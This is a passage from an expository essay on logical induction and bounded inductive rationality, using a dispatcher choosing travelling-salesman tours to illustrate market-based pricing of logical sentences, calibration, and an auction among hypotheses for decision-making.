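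The computer searches through fractional prices until it finds some close enough to such a point. At these prices, the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) euros on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Its total gains therefore stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or €1, so neither it nor any single trader can exploit the market.

### An endless list of maps

The theorems about logical inductors mostly concern infinite lists of sentences. Suppose that for each n, a fixed program takes polynomial time to generate a map with n cities and a length L(n). Let S(n) be the sentence "no tour of map n is shorter than L(n)". Writing down S(n) takes polynomial time, but finding out whether it is true may take exponential time.

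The price of any fixed sentence converges to a limit, provided that the axioms behind the proofs are consistent and the list eventually covers all their consequences. If the price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60. For S(60), the limit is €1 if the sentence is true and zero if it is false. Convergence alone is not very useful, because Held and Karp's method would also eventually determine whether S(60) is true.

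The theorem on timely learning applies when a polynomial-time program can write out a list of sentences that all have proofs. The price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches €1. Suppose S(n) is true for every map n, but its shortest proof is exponentially long. From some day on, the agent is nearly certain of each S(n) on day n, long before its proof appears. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and collect a profit of more than a cent.

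If "S(n) is true for every n" has no proof, its price stays below €1 even in the limit, so the agent never becomes certain that the pattern continues forever. Gaifman suggested in 1964 that a good reasoner's belief in such a general claim should approach certainty once it has seen every instance. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can do this if its beliefs also become fully consistent in the limit.

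Now suppose that only 80 per cent of the sentences S(n) are true. If every infinite selection that a polynomial-time rule can make from the list also contains 80 per cent true sentences, the price of S(n) on day n approaches 80 cents. The rule may use the prices and give sentences fractional weights. The condition fails if, for example, S(n) is true more often when the relaxation's minimum is close to L(n). A trader can use that pattern, so the prices have to reflect it.

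A further theorem covers calibration, the match between prices and how often sentences turn out to be true. Consider all the days on which the price of S(n) is between 75 and 85 cents, and suppose there are infinitely many of them. If the proportion of true sentences among these settles down, it settles between 75 and 85 per cent. If it never settles, it still comes back to that range, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often. (The exact version gives less weight to prices near the ends of the range, so that the count changes continuously.)

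The proportion of true sentences may never settle if many of them depend on one fact. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit of π determines whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. A probability of 50% is right for each sentence, but after a block of a billion true ones, the agent looks badly calibrated.

Feedback solves this problem. If we count only some of the sentences, and a computer can always settle each one before the next one we count comes up, the average difference between probability and truth value approaches zero. But this leaves very few sentences about tours. If we use Held and Karp's method to settle them and start with S(10), the next sentence we can count is roughly S(100,000), because the method takes about 100,000 steps for ten cities. The number of the sentence after that has about 31,000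 digits.

### No assurance about a single map

A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if we changed its prices on finitely many days. We could set every price on day 23 to zero, and all the theorems would still hold. The dispatcher has one map and one day, so the logical induction criterion does not exclude any probability she might give.

There is also no general way to calculate how long the wait will be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can determine, for every provable sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of €1. Such a program would let us decide which sentences have proofs, and no program can do that in general. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory also provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks.

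The construction is far too slow to use. If the combined trader trades 60 sentences on some day, checking a single list of prices as described requires going through 2^60, or about 10^18, combinations of true and false, and the computer may have to check an enormous number of lists. The construction also can't concentrate computation on the map a dispatcher needs. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the method is impractical and compare its role to that of Solomonoff induction, although a computer could carry out their method given enough time, which is not true of Solomonoff induction.

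The theory still improves on Hacking's rule. It shows that uncertainty about logical facts can follow strict principles without requiring omniscience, and that a single condition on betting implies many of those principles. But the dispatcher's record of 100 solved maps is more useful to her than any of the theorems.

### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor may choose badly if it calculates expected utilities from its prices. To compare driving the quick tour with running the solver, it needs to know what to expect from each. But if it is nearly certain that it will not run the solver, it may never learn what would happen if it did, and a trader has hardly any chance to profit from a mistake in that expectation.

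*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) therefore relies only on the rewards an agent actually receives. Hard problems such as the TSP are one motivation for this. Another is to avoid a contradiction that arises when the value of an option depends on the agent's own choice. Suppose a program can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or accept an offer that pays 1 if the program is one that takes the 0.5, and nothing otherwise. If an omniscient program knew it would take the 0.5, it should accept the offer, but if it knew it would accept the offer, it should take the 0.5.

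In their theory, an agent faces one decision after another. Each time it picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is boundedly rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has followed its recommendations often enough to justify rejecting it. The rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

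The paper constructs such an agent by having hypotheses compete in an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines the agent's choice and estimate, and collects the reward. Suppose "drive the quick tour" always bids 0.90, while "run the solver first" has a wealth of 1.10 and bids 0.95. The solver hypothesis wins, but the driver leaves late and the reward is only 0.80, so its wealth falls to 0.95. If the same thing happens again, its wealth falls to 0.80, and it can no longer outbid the quick tour.

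Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round. The total allowance per round shrinks toward zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time. If running the solver becomes worthwhile, for instance because someone buys a faster computer, a hypothesis in favour of running it will get another chance. Tests of bad hypotheses become so rare that they hardly affect the average reward.

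Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the auction satisfies both conditions and needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves. They also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent can satisfy the conditions within the same time limit as its hypotheses. According to another theorem, if an agent can efficiently find an option that guarantees a certain reward each time, its long-run average reward is at least as high as the average guarantee. In the example with the offer, the agent therefore learns to take the certain 0.5.

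For tours, the reward can be the length of the shortest spanning tree divided by the length of the tour driven, a ratio that a computer can calculate quickly. Following each edge of the tree once in each direction, and skipping places already visited, always gives a reward of at least 0.5. The agent's average reward will therefore be at least 0.5 in the long run, whatever else it tries.

The other theorem concerns options whose rewards no efficient method can predict better than by their average. Suppose the agent can either take 0.6 or make a bet that pays 1 if the sentence S(n) is true. If 80 per cent of the sentences are true, and no efficient rule can pick out a group with a different share of true ones, the agent's average reward will be at least 0.8 in the long run. If the sentences are instead about remote binary digits of π, the bet pays 0.5 on average and the agent learns to take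 the 0.6. The theory assumes that the agent receives each reward before its next decision, but on large maps nobody may be able to settle the bet by then.

The theory doesn't imply that the agent finds shortest tours or makes the best use of a given amount of computing. Oesterheld and colleagues write that no theory could tell an agent how to make the best use of ten hours of computing on any given problem. Their agent only aims for the highest reward in the current round, and like a logical inductor, it may behave badly for any finite length of time. But they can describe how to construct such an agent. Bounded optimality, by contrast, applies to an agent from its first decision, but finding a bounded-optimal program is generally hard.

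### Probabilities that depend on the computer

One objection to all these theories is that the probability of a settled fact should not depend on how much computing someone can do. Two dispatchers with the same table of distances may be 58 and 80 per cent sure of the same sentence just because one has computed more. A defender can reply that the results of computations work like evidence, and people with different evidence also have different probabilities. If the dispatchers share their results, they have less reason to disagree.

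This is a good reply, but the dispatcher still has to decide which past results to use. Suppose that on 20 of her 100 solved maps, the quick program's tour was about 40 kilometres longer than the relaxation's minimum, as it is on the new map, and that on 13 of those 20 the shortest tour was at least 15 kilometres longer than the minimum. Then she should perhaps be only 65 per cent sure that no tour of the new map is shorter than 2,315 kilometres. Running the solver would save €35 on average, so she should pay the €25 to run it, but if she used all 100 maps, she should not pay. A logical inductor would eventually learn which set of maps predicts better, because a trader could profit from using it, but the dispatcher has to decide today.

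Computing a probability also costs money. Suppose the dispatcher has not yet compiled her record. Without it, she would rely on the 58 per cent figure and run the solver on every map like this one. If 80 per cent is the right figure, each run loses €5 on average. The record would prevent that loss, but compiling it means solving 100 old maps for €2,500, which she recovers only after 500 new maps.

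She can get the record more cheaply by running the solver on the first 100 maps her drivers need. Each of those runs might also save the hotel bill, so the record costs only €500 on average, which she recovers over the next 100 maps. But she cannot be sure of this in advance, because she would learn the loss of €5 per run from the record itself.
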